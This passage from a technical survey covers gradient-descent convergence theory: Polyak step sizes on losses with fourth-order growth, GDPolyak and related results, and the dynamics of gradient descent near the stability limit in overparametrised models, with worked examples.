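ℓ(w) − ℓ\* ≥ D·d(w)⁴

for some D > 0, where ℓ\* is the minimum loss and d(w) the distance to the nearest minimiser. Their analysis uses a smooth surface through the minimiser, which they call the ravine.

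A version of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem, shows what it looks like:

x⁴ + 10(y − x²)²

The only minimiser is the origin. For each x, the loss is smallest at y = x², so the ravine is this parabola. Along the parabola the loss is x⁴, which grows more slowly than quadratically near the origin. Moving off it vertically by a distance h adds 10h².

To construct the ravine in general, we split the directions at the minimiser into flat ones, where the Hessian has zero curvature, and steep ones, where the curvature is positive. For each small displacement in the flat directions, we choose the displacement in the steep directions that minimises the loss. By the implicit function theorem, there is exactly one such choice nearby, and it varies smoothly with the flat displacement. The resulting points form the ravine, which contains every nearby minimiser. If the loss has the Morse–Bott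 property, the ravine is the minimum manifold M.

At a minimiser, the loss can't have a cubic term along the ravine, because that term would take the loss below its minimum on one side. So if the loss grows at least like the fourth power of the distance, it grows exactly at that order. When there is a continuum of minimisers, Davis and colleagues also require the Hessian to have the same rank at all of them. The cross fails this condition because the rank is 1 on its arms and 0 at the origin, so their theorem does not cover the origin.

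### One long step after many short ones

The long step follows a rule that Polyak introduced in 1969:

w′ = w − [(ℓ(w) − ℓ\*)/‖∇ℓ(w)‖²] ∇ℓ(w)

Its length is (ℓ − ℓ\*)/‖∇ℓ‖, the distance after which the loss would reach its minimum if it kept falling at its current rate. On the diagonal of ½x²y², the loss is ½x⁴ and the squared gradient norm is 2x⁶, so the step size is 1/(4x²) and

x′ = x − x³/(4x²) = ¾x

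Each Polyak step therefore multiplies the loss by (¾)⁴ ≈ 0.32. Starting from (1, 1), the loss falls below 10⁻¹² after 24 Polyak steps, whereas gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1 needs 3.5 million. Over those 24 steps, the Polyak step size grows from 0.25 to about 140,000.

Away from the diagonal, a Polyak step multiplies this loss by a factor between 0.25 and 0.32, so the method converges quickly even though the theorem does not apply. It also leads to a different endpoint from gradient descent. Starting from (1, 0.99), Polyak steps reach a loss of 10⁻¹² near (0.105, 0) in about 20 steps, while gradient descent with η = 0.1 ends near (0.138, 0).

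Polyak steps alone are not enough when the loss also has a steep direction. Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, illustrate the mechanism with x² + y⁴, whose ravine is the y-axis. On the axis, a Polyak step multiplies y by ¾. The results are different at points off the axis:

| Start | Polyak step size | End | Effect |
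|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | 6.25 | (0, 0.075) | y falls by 25% |
| (0.001, 0.1) | 5.05 | (−0.009, 0.080) | y falls by 20%, x grows ninefold |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.25 | (0.050, 0.099) | y falls by 1% |

At (0.1, 0.1) the steep direction dominates both the loss and the gradient, so the step is short and y hardly changes. At (0.001, 0.1) the step is long enough to reduce y, but it is five times the stability limit for the steep direction, where the curvature is 2, so the iterate lands farther from the ravine. Short steps with η = 0.25 bring it back toward the ravine, because each one halves x and leaves y almost unchanged.

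GDPolyak, a method by Davis and colleagues, repeats a block of many short gradient steps followed by one Polyak step. In their test on the Rosenbrock function, with 100 short steps of size 0.0125 per block, GDPolyak converged linearly, while constant-size steps alone and Polyak steps alone both converged sublinearly. *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize* (2025) notes that for smooth convex losses in general, the known guarantee for Polyak steps alone is an error of order 1/t after t steps, no better than for a constant step size.

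#### What "nearly linear" means

Let d be the current distance to the minimiser. Before a Polyak step, the distance to the ravine must be small compared with d³, so that most of the gradient points along the ravine. In the example, 2x must be small compared with 4y³. The Polyak step can leave the iterate at a distance of order d from the ravine. The next block of short steps must therefore reduce this distance from order d to a small fraction of d³, which takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/d).

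Reaching an accuracy ε also takes about log(1/ε) Polyak steps. The total number of gradient evaluations is therefore of order log²(1/ε), whereas linear convergence needs only log(1/ε). Reaching a loss of 10⁻¹² takes about four times as many evaluations as reaching 10⁻⁶, compared with 1,000 times as many when the loss falls like 1/t². The guarantee applies only when the start is close enough to a minimiser and the short steps are small enough, and the theorem does not give numerical values for either threshold.

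### Where the slow growth comes from

#### Matrix sensing

In matrix sensing, the task is to recover a symmetric matrix of rank r, without negative eigenvalues, from known weighted sums of its entries. The model is BBᵀ, where B has k columns. Suppose first that we observe every entry. In suitable coordinates, the target has a diagonal r × r block D with positive entries and zeros everywhere else. If P stands for the first r rows of B and Q for the others, the loss is

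‖PPᵀ − D‖² + 2‖PQᵀ‖² + ‖QQᵀ‖²

and Q is zero at every minimiser. If k = r, then P is invertible near a minimiser and the second term grows quadratically in every direction of Q. If k is larger than r, some non-zero matrices Q satisfy PQᵀ = 0, and in those directions only the third term grows, like the fourth power of Q. The ravine consists of the matrices B with PPᵀ = D and PQᵀ = 0.

Davis and colleagues prove fourth-order growth and constant rank for incomplete measurements too, provided that, for every matrix of rank at most k + r, the mean squared measurement is within 50 per cent of the matrix's squared norm. GDPolyak then converges nearly linearly from any start close enough to the minimisers. In their test on a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2, with k = 4 and 300 short steps per block, GDPolyak again converged nearly linearly, while the two simpler methods converged sublinearly.

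#### A single neuron

In the problem that Xu and Du studied, suppose the student has two neurons w₁ and w₂ and the teacher is v. The student is exact when both neurons point in the direction of v and w₁ + w₂ = v. The ravine consists of all pairs with w₁ + w₂ = v, whatever their directions. If two neurons in the ravine are a small angle θ apart, the student is wrong only on inputs that activate one neuron and not the other. The probability of such an input is proportional to θ, and the squared error on it is proportional to θ², so the loss grows like θ³.

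On a purely cubic loss, a Polyak step multiplies the distance to the minimiser by ⅔. Davis and colleagues also prove nearly linear convergence here, near solutions in which neither neuron is close to zero. Their proof covers only two student neurons, although the t⁻³ law also holds for more than two.

#### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture models data as a weighted sum of normal distributions, and its loss measures the difference between the model's distribution and the true one. Suppose two equally weighted components must match a single normal distribution. Shifting both centres in the same direction raises the loss quadratically, but moving them apart symmetrically raises it only at fourth order.

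Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel fitted 20 components to a mixture of three, with one Polyak step after every 20 gradient steps. Each group of fitted components that represented the same true component had to converge to a common centre. Gradient steps alone reduced the spread within each group slowly, while each Polyak step reduced it sharply. The Polyak steps also moved each group's average slightly away from the true centre, but the following gradient steps corrected this.

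### A shorter proof for convex losses

*A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2026) avoids working with the ravine directly by assuming that the loss is convex near a unique minimiser. Convexity makes some of the third derivatives vanish at that point, so the ravine stays close enough to its tangent plane for a fixed split into steep and flat directions to work. The proof tracks the steep part of the gradient. Each short step reduces this part by a constant factor until fourth-order growth dominates. Convexity also ensures that no step increases the distance to the minimiser.

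These assumptions exclude most overparametrised models, which have a continuum of minimisers and are usually not convex near them. But the proof also leads to a rule for timing the Polyak steps, which we can try on any loss. The algorithm computes the ratio

(ℓ − ℓ\*)/‖∇ℓ‖^(4/3)

and takes a Polyak step whenever it exceeds a threshold. Where growth is of fourth order, the loss scales like d⁴ and the gradient like d³, so the ratio does not depend on d. Where the steep directions dominate, it shrinks like d^(2/3). For x² + y⁴ it is 0.157 everywhere on the ravine but only 0.018 at (0.01, 0.01).

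Davis and Drusvyatskiy compared this rule with GDPolyak after tuning both methods separately on each problem:

| Problem | Iterations, GDPolyak | Iterations, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock function | 2,550 | 605 |
| Matrix sensing | 11,055 | 5,418 |
| Single neuron | 320 | 115 |

None of the three problems satisfies the assumptions of the short proof, so no theory yet guarantees the rule's success on them. For the single neuron, the loss grows cubically and the ratio shrinks like d^(1/3) even on the ravine, so a fixed threshold would eventually stop triggering Polyak steps. Replacing the exponent 4/3 with 3/2 would keep the ratio constant in this case.

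### Knowing the minimum loss

Every Polyak step requires the value of ℓ\*. For a least-squares model that can fit its data exactly, ℓ\* = 0, so no extra computation is needed to find it.

If no exact fit exists, setting ℓ\* to zero can make the steps far too long. Suppose the loss on the diagonal is ½x⁴ + 10⁻⁶. At x = 0.01 the assumed excess loss is about half the gradient, so the Polyak step has length about 0.5 and leads to x ≈ −0.49. The loss rises from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.03. GDPolyak returns the best point it has visited, so the jump does not worsen the result, but the run makes no further progress.

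Davis and colleagues give a variant of GDPolyak that needs only a lower bound on ℓ\*. It uses the bound in place of ℓ\* and halves the Polyak steps. After each round, it replaces the bound with the average of the bound and the lowest loss found, then starts again. As long as the new bound stays below ℓ\*, each round at least halves its distance from ℓ\*. If the new bound rises above ℓ\*, the Polyak steps in the round just finished were between half and all of the correct size, so that round converged. Repeating the rounds increases the number of steps from order log²(1/ε) to log³(1/ε).

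A small error in ℓ\* matters only late in a run. Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel changed the weights of the true mixture by relative amounts between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ but kept the student's weights fixed. This made an exact fit impossible, but they still used ℓ\* = 0. With small mismatches, the loss fell about as fast as before, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the square of the mismatch. Larger mismatches made it level off earlier and could disrupt the fast phase.

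## Steps near the stability limit: models with one output

With a fixed step size, gradient descent can settle only on part of M. In the running example with η = 0.5, it can converge to minimisers with sharpness below 4, but almost no starting point leads to a sharper one. We can identify the minimisers it almost never reaches from the quadratic approximation, but to find out where the iterates go instead, we need the next two terms of the Taylor series. A model with one output is the simplest case because M then has a single normal direction.

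### Minimisers out of reach

Gradient descent usually has probability zero of ending at any given point of M, so Chemnitz and colleagues define stability using small patches of M. A minimiser is stable if, for every patch of M around it, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges into that patch has positive volume. They show that ηλ < 2 is sufficient for stability near the minimiser and that ηλ ≤ 2 is necessary. *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (2024) proves a more general result that also covers random batches.

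For one output, the argument that excludes minimisers with ηλ > 2 has three steps.

1. Near such a minimiser, each step multiplies the normal error by a number below −1. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, the starts whose iterates stay nearby forever lie on a surface of dimension p − 1. Points of M never move, so this surface contains the nearby part of M. M has dimension p − 1 too, so the two coincide.
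2. A run that converges to this minimiser must stay nearby from some step onwards. It must therefore land exactly on M after finitely many steps.
3. M has zero volume. Provided that the update never maps a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume, the starts that land on M after one step have zero volume, and so do those that need two steps, three steps and so on. The union of all these sets also has zero volume.

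Some exceptional starts do lead to minimisers whose sharpness is above the stability limit. With η = 0.5, one step from (3.8106, 1.5745) leads to about (−0.126, −7.952), on the second branch of the hyperbola, where the sharpness is 63 and the limit is 4. But the starts that reach the hyperbola in one step form a curve. A start slightly off that curve misses the hyperbola, and the error then grows.

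In the example, the minimiser with imbalance c = x² − y² has sharpness √(c² + 4). It is within the limit 2/η when

c² ≤ 4/η² − 4

For η = 0.5, this allows |c| up to 3.46, so x is at most 1.93 on the positive branch. For η = 0.9, |c| is at most 0.97 and x is at most 1.26. At η = 1, only (1, 1) is left.

#### When the update collapses a region

The third step of the argument fails if the update map sends a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. A map that never does this is called non-singular. The map for the quadratic ½λw² with η = 1/λ is singular, because one step sends every starting point to the minimum. A smooth update map is non-singular if its Jacobian, I − ηH(w), is invertible at all w outside a set of zero volume.

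Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, verify this for linear networks, whose output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. For these networks, the determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in the weights. This polynomial is not zero everywhere, so the set of weights where it is zero has zero volume.

They also state the result for any analytic loss whose Hessian has at least one non-constant eigenvalue, but that condition is too weak. The loss ½x² + y⁴ satisfies it, yet with η = 1 every step maps the whole plane into the line x = 0. It is sufficient that no eigenvalue is constant and equal to 1/η across the parameter space. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the result to piecewise analytic activations, such as ReLU, and also finds that some step sizes should be avoided.

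#### A critical step size for linear networks

For a linear network with squared loss, the sharpness grows without bound as the weights move away from the origin along M, so it has a positive minimum λ\*. If η exceeds 2/λ\*, no minimiser satisfies the stability limit. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that above some critical step size, gradient descent converges to a minimiser only from a set of starting points with zero volume. For ½(xy − 1)², the critical step size is 1. They plot runs with η = 0.4, which converge to the reachable part of the hyperbola, and a run with η = 1.1, which does not converge.

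Their general definition of the critical value uses the smallest positive curvature, which can make the critical value infinite when the model has several outputs. For the 2 × 2 problem ½‖W₂W₁ − I‖², the matrices W₁ = diag(a, 1/a) and W₂ = diag(1/a, a) fit exactly, and their smallest positive curvature is 2/a², which tends to zero as a grows. Using the largest curvature instead avoids this problem, and for the argument it is enough that the largest curvature exceeds 2/η.

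### Two equations for the motion near M

To see how the iterates leave an unstable part of M, write the current parameters as w = w̄ + vn, where w̄ is the foot point, n the unit normal there and v the signed distance. Let g₃ and g₄ be the third and fourth derivatives of the loss along the normal line at w̄. The normal component of the gradient is then

λv + ½g₃v² + (1/6)g₄v³

up to terms of order v⁴, and the tangential component is ½v²∇λ to leading order, as for small steps. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

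w̄ ↦ w̄ − ½ηv²∇λ

v ↦ (1 − ηλ)v − ½ηg₃v² − (1/6)ηg₄v³

The first equation, which also holds for small steps, is gradient descent on the sharpness along M. Its step size is ½ηv², so the foot point moves faster when the normal error is larger.

What happens to v at the stability limit depends on the higher terms. If ηλ = 2, the linear term only changes the sign of v. Applying the second equation twice with λ held fixed, we find that the quadratic terms cancel, because the iterate is on opposite sides of M at the two steps. The result is

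v ↦ v − 2bv³, with b = (½ηg₃)² − (1/6)ηg₄

If b is positive, the cubic term reduces the oscillation, and if b is negative, it makes the oscillation grow. MacDonald and colleagues change coordinates to remove the quadratic term and rescale v by √b. To third order, the normal equation becomes

V ↦ (1 − ηλ)V + V³

This is the normal form of a flip bifurcation, in which a fixed point loses stability and a cycle of two alternating points appears. Their proof of the coordinate change had a flaw, which MacDonald and Vidal repaired.

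In the running example, the residual at distance v along the normal from a minimiser with sharpness S is v√S + v²/S. Expanding the loss gives g₃ = 6/√S and g₄ = 12/S², so at the stability limit

b = 32/S³

This is positive everywhere on M. It equals 4 at (1, 1) but only 0.36 at the minimiser with c = 4, where the sharpness is 4.47, so the restoring effect is much weaker at sharp minimisers.

### What the theorem assumes

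MacDonald and colleagues need four assumptions, each for a different part of the argument.

1. The target is a regular value of f, so M is a manifold, and f is analytic near M. Analyticity allows them to use theorems from complex dynamics, which they need for the convergence proofs.
2. Some line segment through the flattest minimiser, perpendicular to M, is invariant: gradient descent started on it stays on it. In the example this is the diagonal x = y. The assumption makes the third-order error in the foot-point equation vanish at the flattest minimiser. Without it, that error could keep pushing the foot point away.
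3. The coefficient b is positive on M for step sizes near the local stability limit. This gives the cubic term the sign that restrains the oscillation.
4. The sharpness is strongly convex along M in a ball around the flattest minimiser, and at that minimiser its second derivative has the same value a in every direction along M. Gradient descent on the sharpness then has a unique target and a definite rate.

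The first three are enough for the two equations, and the fourth is needed only for the convergence theorems. The fourth requires convexity only of the sharpness along M, so it can hold even though the loss is not convex. In the example, moving a short distance s along M from (1, 1) changes the sharpness from 2 to about 2 + 2s², so a is 4.

MacDonald and colleagues prove that all four assumptions hold for products of any number of scalar parameters with a non-zero target. They still hold if we insert activations between the factors, as long as each activation is the identity near the values it takes at the flattest minimiser. For p factors and target 1, the flattest minimiser has all parameters equal to 1 and sharpness p, so the critical step size is 2/p.

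### Below the limit at the flattest point

Suppose η is below 2/λ\* but slightly above the limit for the minimiser nearest to the start. The normal error grows at first, and while it grows the foot point moves towards lower sharpness. After finitely many steps the sharpness falls below 2/η, after which the error shrinks exponentially. The steps along M shrink with the square of the error, so the foot point stops before it reaches the flattest minimiser.

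We can follow this in the example with η = 0.5, starting from r = 0.1 and c = 4. The recursion for the pair (r, c) gives:

| Step | Residual r | Imbalance c | Sharpness √(c² + 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| 3 | −0.190 | 3.95 | 4.43 |
| 6 | 0.308 | 3.79 | 4.29 |
| 9 | −0.423 | 3.45 | 3.99 |
| 12 | 0.291 | 3.07 | 3.66 |
| 15 | −0.160 | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| 20 | 0.039 | 2.88 | 3.51 |

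The last column gives the sharpness of the minimiser with the current value of c. It falls below the limit of 4 at step 9, where |r| also peaks. By then the loss has risen to 18 times its initial value. The oscillation takes about ten more steps to die out and keeps reducing c until then, so the run ends at a sharpness of 3.51 rather than just below 4. Gradient flow from the same start would end at a minimiser with sharpness 4.47, which gradient descent with this step size cannot reach.

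The theorem also bounds the length of the unstable phase. The bound grows like 1/v₀², where v₀ is the initial normal error, because the foot point moves at a speed proportional to v². This bound is loose when ηλ is clearly above 2. In the example, the initial multiplier is about −1.24, so a starting error 100 times smaller adds only about 22 steps, whereas the bound becomes 10,000 times larger.

The theorem covers only starting points where ηλ slightly exceeds 2. Chemnitz and colleagues plot a run from (2.5, 0.41), which is close to a much sharper part of the hyperbola. We computed this run for ½(xy − 1)² with η = 0.5. At the start ηλ is about 3.2, and the error |xy − 1| more than doubles at each of the first five steps. The product xy reaches 3.05 at step 6 and −0.89 at step 7. At step 8 the iterate is at (−0.04, −0.14), close to the saddle at the origin, and it then converges to a point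 near (−1, −1), the flattest minimiser on the other branch. The run ends at a flatter minimiser, but we cannot predict its path from expansions around M.

### Exactly at the limit

If η = 2/λ\*, only the flattest minimiser meets the stability limit. The linear multiplier there is −1, so only the cubic term shrinks the oscillation. MacDonald and colleagues prove that the normal error and the distance from the foot point to the flattest minimiser both fall like t^(−1/2).

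For the example this means η = 1. Expanding two steps of the recursion for small r and c and dividing by two gives the average change per step:

change in |r| ≈ −2|r|³ + ¼|r|c²

change in |c| ≈ −r²|c|

The positive term in the first line is the effect of the remaining excess sharpness, which sustains the oscillation. In the long run |c| approaches 2|r|, and

|r| ≈ 1/√(2t), |c| ≈ √(2/t)

After 10,000 steps, |r| is about 0.007 and |c| about 0.014. The sharpness is then only 0.00005 above its minimum, but the loss, ½r² ≈ 1/(4t), would take about 250 billion steps to reach 10⁻¹². With η = 0.9, gradient descent started on the diagonal at r = 0.1 reaches the same loss in about 50 steps.

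The theorem also requires a < bλ\*. If the sharpness stayed at λ\*, |V| would shrink like 1/√(2t) and the foot point's distance from the flattest minimiser like t^(−a/(2bλ\*)). Under the condition, a/(2bλ\*) is less than ½, so this distance would shrink more slowly than |V|. But a foot point that is farther away has more excess sharpness, which keeps the oscillation larger and so moves the foot point faster. The two effects balance when both quantities fall like t^(−1/2). In the example, a is 4 and bλ\* is 8, so the condition holds, and without the feedback |c| would shrink only like t^(−1/4). When the condition fails, MacDonald and colleagues still expect convergence to the same point, with the foot point approaching it faster than t^(−1/2), but they know of no example.

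### Slightly above the limit

For η just above 2/λ\*, no minimiser is stable. Instead, the normal form has a stable cycle in which V alternates between values close to √(ηλ\* − 2) and −√(ηλ\* − 2). Because the oscillation no longer dies out, the foot point keeps moving and approaches the flattest minimiser exponentially. MacDonald and colleagues prove that the iterates converge to a two-step cycle around that minimiser, at a rate proportional to ηλ\* − 2. Their proof covers only starts within a distance proportional to √(ηλ\* − 2), so the region where convergence is guaranteed shrinks as η approaches 2/λ\*.

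We can find the cycle in the example exactly. On the diagonal, one step replaces x by (1 + η)x − ηx³. If two different positive values x₁ and x₂ map to each other, adding and subtracting the two equations gives

x₁x₂ = 1/η, x₁² + x₂² = 1 + 1/η

These equations have two different real solutions only when η is above 1. For η = 1.01 the cycle alternates between (1.046, 1.046) and (0.947, 0.947), with residuals of 0.094 and −0.104. The normal-form formula gives about 0.1 for |r|. Each step multiplies c by 1 − η²r², so c shrinks by about 1 per cent per step and falls to a hundredth of its value in 460 steps. The loss stays near 0.005.

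The derivative of the two-step map on the cycle is 9 − 2(1 + η)². It lies between −1 and 1 for η between 1 and √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236, so the cycle is stable on the diagonal in that range. For larger η, longer cycles and chaos can appear. The theorem of MacDonald and colleagues does not cover these behaviours.

To find a flat minimiser, a practitioner can use such a cycle and then reduce the step size. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) points out that reducing the step size below the limit turns stable oscillations into convergence. In the example, switching from η = 1.01 to η = 0.5 removes the oscillation within a few steps, and the run ends near (1, 1) because c has already become small. This schedule avoids the slow convergence at η = 1.

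### Numerical tests with five factors

MacDonald and colleagues tested all three predictions on a product of five scalar parameters, with five initialisations for each range of step sizes. They plotted the foot point's distance from the flattest minimiser, the size of the normal error and the excess sharpness.

- Below the limit, the normal error first grew and then fell rapidly to zero, while the excess sharpness levelled off above zero.
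- At the limit, the error rose at first in some runs and fell from the start in others. All the runs then showed power-law decay, both of the error and of the distance to the flattest minimiser.
- Above the limit, the normal error settled on a two-step cycle, and the foot point approached the flattest minimiser exponentially.

These runs satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction, so they test whether its predictions are visible at practical distances from M, not whether larger networks satisfy the assumptions. MacDonald and colleagues also assume that training starts near M, though they see no reason to expect this from standard initialisations. They conjecture that gradient descent quickly moves close to M during the early phase when sharpness rises.

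### When a stable oscillation exists

The normal form shows that the effect of exceeding the stability limit depends on the loss. Mulayoff and Stich illustrate this with ½x² + ¼x⁴ and ½x² − ¼x⁴, which have the same curvature at zero and the same stability limit, η = 2. Just above this limit, gradient descent diverges on the first loss. On the second it settles on a two-step cycle, because the curvature decreases with distance from the minimum. At η = 2.1 this cycle alternates between about 0.22 and −0.22. At larger step sizes, longer cycles and chaos replace it, and the iterates diverge for η above 4.

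For an isolated minimiser in several dimensions, they prove an exact criterion. Let u be the direction of largest curvature, which must be unique, and let λᵢ be the curvature in each eigenvector direction eᵢ. Just above the limit, a stable two-step cycle exists if and only if

3 Σᵢ (D³ℓ[u, u, eᵢ])²/λᵢ > D⁴ℓ[u, u, u, u]

where D³ℓ and D⁴ℓ are the third and fourth derivatives in the directions in brackets. Chen and Bruna had earlier proposed a version with only the term for u itself, as a necessary condition. Since every term in the sum is positive or zero, that version is sufficient but not necessary.

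A stable cycle can exist even when Chen and Bruna's condition fails. For the function ½x² + (1/10)y² + βx²y + (1/10)x⁴, the third derivative along the steepest direction, x, is zero at the origin, so their condition fails for every β. But the term for the y direction is 60β² and the right-hand side is 2.4, so a stable cycle exists when |β| is above 0.2. In numerical runs, gradient descent settled on two-step cycles above this threshold and diverged below it.

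The criterion does not apply on M, because the sum divides by the curvature in each direction and the tangential curvatures are zero. For a tangent direction e, the third derivative D³ℓ[u, u, e] is the rate at which the sharpness changes along e. Unless it is zero, the oscillation keeps moving the foot point along M, so no fixed cycle forms there.

In *A Bifurcation Theory Framework*, Gan handles this by analysing the cycle in the normal directions only and treating the drift separately. Gan proves that if b is positive at a minimiser, the sharpness is not stationary along M there, and η = 2/λ for that minimiser, then gradient descent converges to a point of M from any start in some neighbourhood of the minimiser. This neighbourhood contains minimisers on both sides of the stability limit. In the example, the theorem covers every point of the hyperbola except (1, 1), where the sharpness is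 stationary and the result of MacDonald and colleagues applies instead. Gan does not give the neighbourhood's size or a convergence rate.

### Losses that end just below the limit

In the run with η = 0.5, the final sharpness was 12 per cent below the limit. For many other losses of the form f(xy), gradient descent stops much closer to it. In *Product-Stability*, Gan attributes this to the number

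α = 3(f‴)² − f⁗f″

evaluated at the minimum z\* of f, and calls f product-stable there if α is positive. If we compute b for the one-variable loss f at its own stability limit, we get α/(3(f″)²), so α > 0 means that gradient descent on f alone has a stable two-step cycle just above the limit.

With two parameters and a small η, the product z = xy follows almost the same path as gradient descent on f with step size η(x² + y²). Training has three phases. First, z approaches the two-step cycle for the current value of x² + y². Then x² + y² slowly falls, and z follows the cycle as it contracts. When the sharpness drops just below 2/η, the cycle disappears and z converges to z\*. For small enough η and a start at which ηλ is slightly above 2 by a fixed margin, Gan proves that the final sharpness is

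2/η − 3(f″)⁴η/α

plus terms of order η^(5/3). The margin is necessary, since runs started too close to the limit can end at a different sharpness. For (x²y² − 1)², f″ is 8 and α is 1,536, which gives 2/η − 8η. With η = 0.01 the predicted sharpness is 199.92, compared with a limit of 200.

Binary cross-entropy is also product-stable for every label probability q. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the loss has a finite minimum and α = 2s²(1 − 3s), where s = q(1 − q). This α is positive because s is at most ¼. For the plain squared loss, f‴ and f⁗ are both zero, so α is zero and the theorem does not cover the running example.

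The coefficient b for f(xy) explains the difference. At the stability limit,

b = (η/6)[αS²/f″ + 24f‴z\* + 96f″z\*²/S²]

where S = x² + y². (The formula in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework* lacks two of these squares, which a direct expansion restores.) When η is small, the minimisers at the limit have a large S, so the first term dominates if α is positive. For ½(xy − 1)² only the last term remains, and it is small at large S.

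With b this small, the cycle would be very large. At c = 4 and η = 0.5, the normal form gives a residual of about 1.7, far outside the range where the expansion is accurate. In the actual run, |r| reaches only 0.42 before the drift along M ends the instability. The oscillation therefore never settles on a slowly contracting cycle, and the sharpness goes well past the limit.

Gan also estimated a multivariate version of α for a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The estimate was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around 2/η, which agrees with the observed stability. However, the definition assumes a positive definite Hessian at a minimiser, so Gan had to replace the inverse Hessian with a pseudoinverse and evaluate the expression during training.

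### What counts as a large step

For a fixed step size, "large" can mean above the limit for the nearest minimiser, as in the first of the three cases, or above the limit for every minimiser, as in Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's result. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, define the term for step sizes that change during the run. Let l be the largest value of

‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖/‖w − w′‖

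over points w′ on a segment that starts at w and runs in the direction of the gradient step. On a quadratic in one variable, l is the curvature. A step is large if η is at least 1/l and, at that iteration or one of the next P, the step size exceeds 2/l. The definition therefore requires repeated violations of the local limit but allows smaller steps in between.

The run with η = 0.5 eventually stops meeting this definition, because ηλ is 1.75 at its endpoint. The two-step cycle at η = 1.01 meets it forever, so a sequence of large steps need not converge. The gradients at the cycle's two points are equal and opposite, so the change in gradient divided by the distance between the points is exactly 2/η. Measured from (1.046, 1.046), this ratio is larger over shorter distances, so l is larger than 2/η.

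Galli and colleagues choose the steps with a line search, which accepts a step if the new loss is sufficiently far below a reference value that may be higher than the current loss. If a trial step fails this test, the method halves it, and if it passes, the method keeps doubling it while the test still holds. They prove that this line search makes the gradient tend to zero if the set of parameters with loss no higher than the initial loss is compact. This condition excludes ½(xy − 1)² and most models that fit their data exactly, because the set then contains M, which is unbounded.

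A vanishing gradient also doesn't guarantee a minimiser. Galli and colleagues trained several image classifiers on subsets of 5,000 images, and ηλ was often above 2 from the start. In many runs with squared error and K classes, the sharpness fell to 2/K, which they prove is its minimum over parameter space. Some of these runs stayed at this sharpness for many iterations with a high loss, near points that appear to be saddles. The saddle in the running example is also less sharp than the minimisers, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 1 compared with at least 2 on M.

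To keep the iterates out of these regions, Galli and colleagues capped the step size η below K, the stability limit when the sharpness is 2/K. The sharpness tends to hover near 2/η, so smaller steps keep it above 2/K. With the cap, the runs that had been stuck reduced their training loss.

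## Steps near the stability limit: models with many outputs

A model with one output has one normal direction, so only one error can oscillate. Fitting 50 images with ten outputs each gives 500 normal directions, each with its own curvature. In July 2026, MacDonald and Vidal extended the normal form and the three convergence theorems to any number of outputs or data points. Near the stability limit, only the error in the direction of largest curvature keeps oscillating, while the others die out. They also had to cover flattest minimisers that form a continuum, because even the simplest models with several outputs may have no isolated one.

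### A factorisation with eight parameters

One example is a two-layer linear network whose output is the product W₂W₁ of two 2 × 2 matrices and whose target is the diagonal matrix τ = diag(1, ½). The loss is ½‖W₂W₁ − τ‖², half the sum of the squared errors in the four entries. This is the same as training on the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the columns of τ as targets. There are eight parameters and four constraints, so M has dimension 4. On M, W₁ can be any invertible matrix, and W₂ is then τW₁⁻¹.

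The tangent kernel K maps a matrix Z of output errors to W₂W₂ᵀZ + ZW₁ᵀW₁. Each of its four eigenvalues is therefore the sum of a squared singular value of W₂ and a squared singular value of W₁. Writing s₁(W) for the largest singular value of a matrix, we get

λ = s₁(W₁)² + s₁(W₂)²

for the sharpness on M, which has the same form as x² + y² on the hyperbola. It is at least 2s₁(W₁)s₁(W₂), and this is at least twice the largest singular value of the product, which is 1. The minimum sharpness is therefore λ\* = 2, as in the running example.

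The minimisers that reach this value, and at which no other direction has the same curvature, are

W₁ = R·diag(1, s), W₂ = diag(1, 1/(2s))·Rᵀ

where R is a rotation and s lies between ½ and 1, together with a mirror-image copy in which s is negative. They form the manifold F of flattest minimisers. It has two dimensions, the angle of R and the number s, so each copy has the shape of an open cylinder. MacDonald and Vidal describe F as a fibre bundle over a circle. The circle contains the possible angles, and over each angle stands the same arc of the hyperbola on which the two smaller factors multiply to ½.

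Rotating the hidden layer does not change the sharpness. At a flattest minimiser, the first layer sends the input (1, 0) to a unit vector u in the two-dimensional hidden space, and the second layer sends u to the output (1, 0). Any other unit vector would work equally well, provided it is the same for both layers. If we replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Qᵀ for a rotation Q, the product W₂W₁ stays the same because QᵀQ = I. The replacement also preserves all distances in parameter space, so the loss has the same shape around the new point as around the old one. With tanh units between the layers, a general rotation would change the output, so the argument works only for linear layers.

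M has two more dimensions than F, and the sharpness rises along both of them:

| Movement along M | Second derivative of sharpness at s = 0.71 | At s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the hidden space | 0 | 0 |
| Increase s and reduce 1/(2s) | 0 | 0 |
| Increase the top singular value of W₁ and reduce that of W₂ | 4 | 4 |
| Stretch the hidden space at an oblique angle to u and undo this in W₂ | 8 | 28 |

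The 4 in the third row is the value we found at (1, 1) on the hyperbola. The value in the last row grows without bound as s approaches 1, where a second direction has the same curvature as the top one.

MacDonald and Vidal prove that, for L layers and a target with largest singular value σ₁, the minimum sharpness is Lσ₁^(2−2/L). For matrix factorisation, the critical step size of Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, above which gradient descent converges from almost no starting point, is therefore 2/(Lσ₁^(2−2/L)). With σ₁ = 1, it falls from 1 for two layers to 0.2 for ten. There is then one sphere over F's base for each hidden layer, with as many coordinates as the layer has units.

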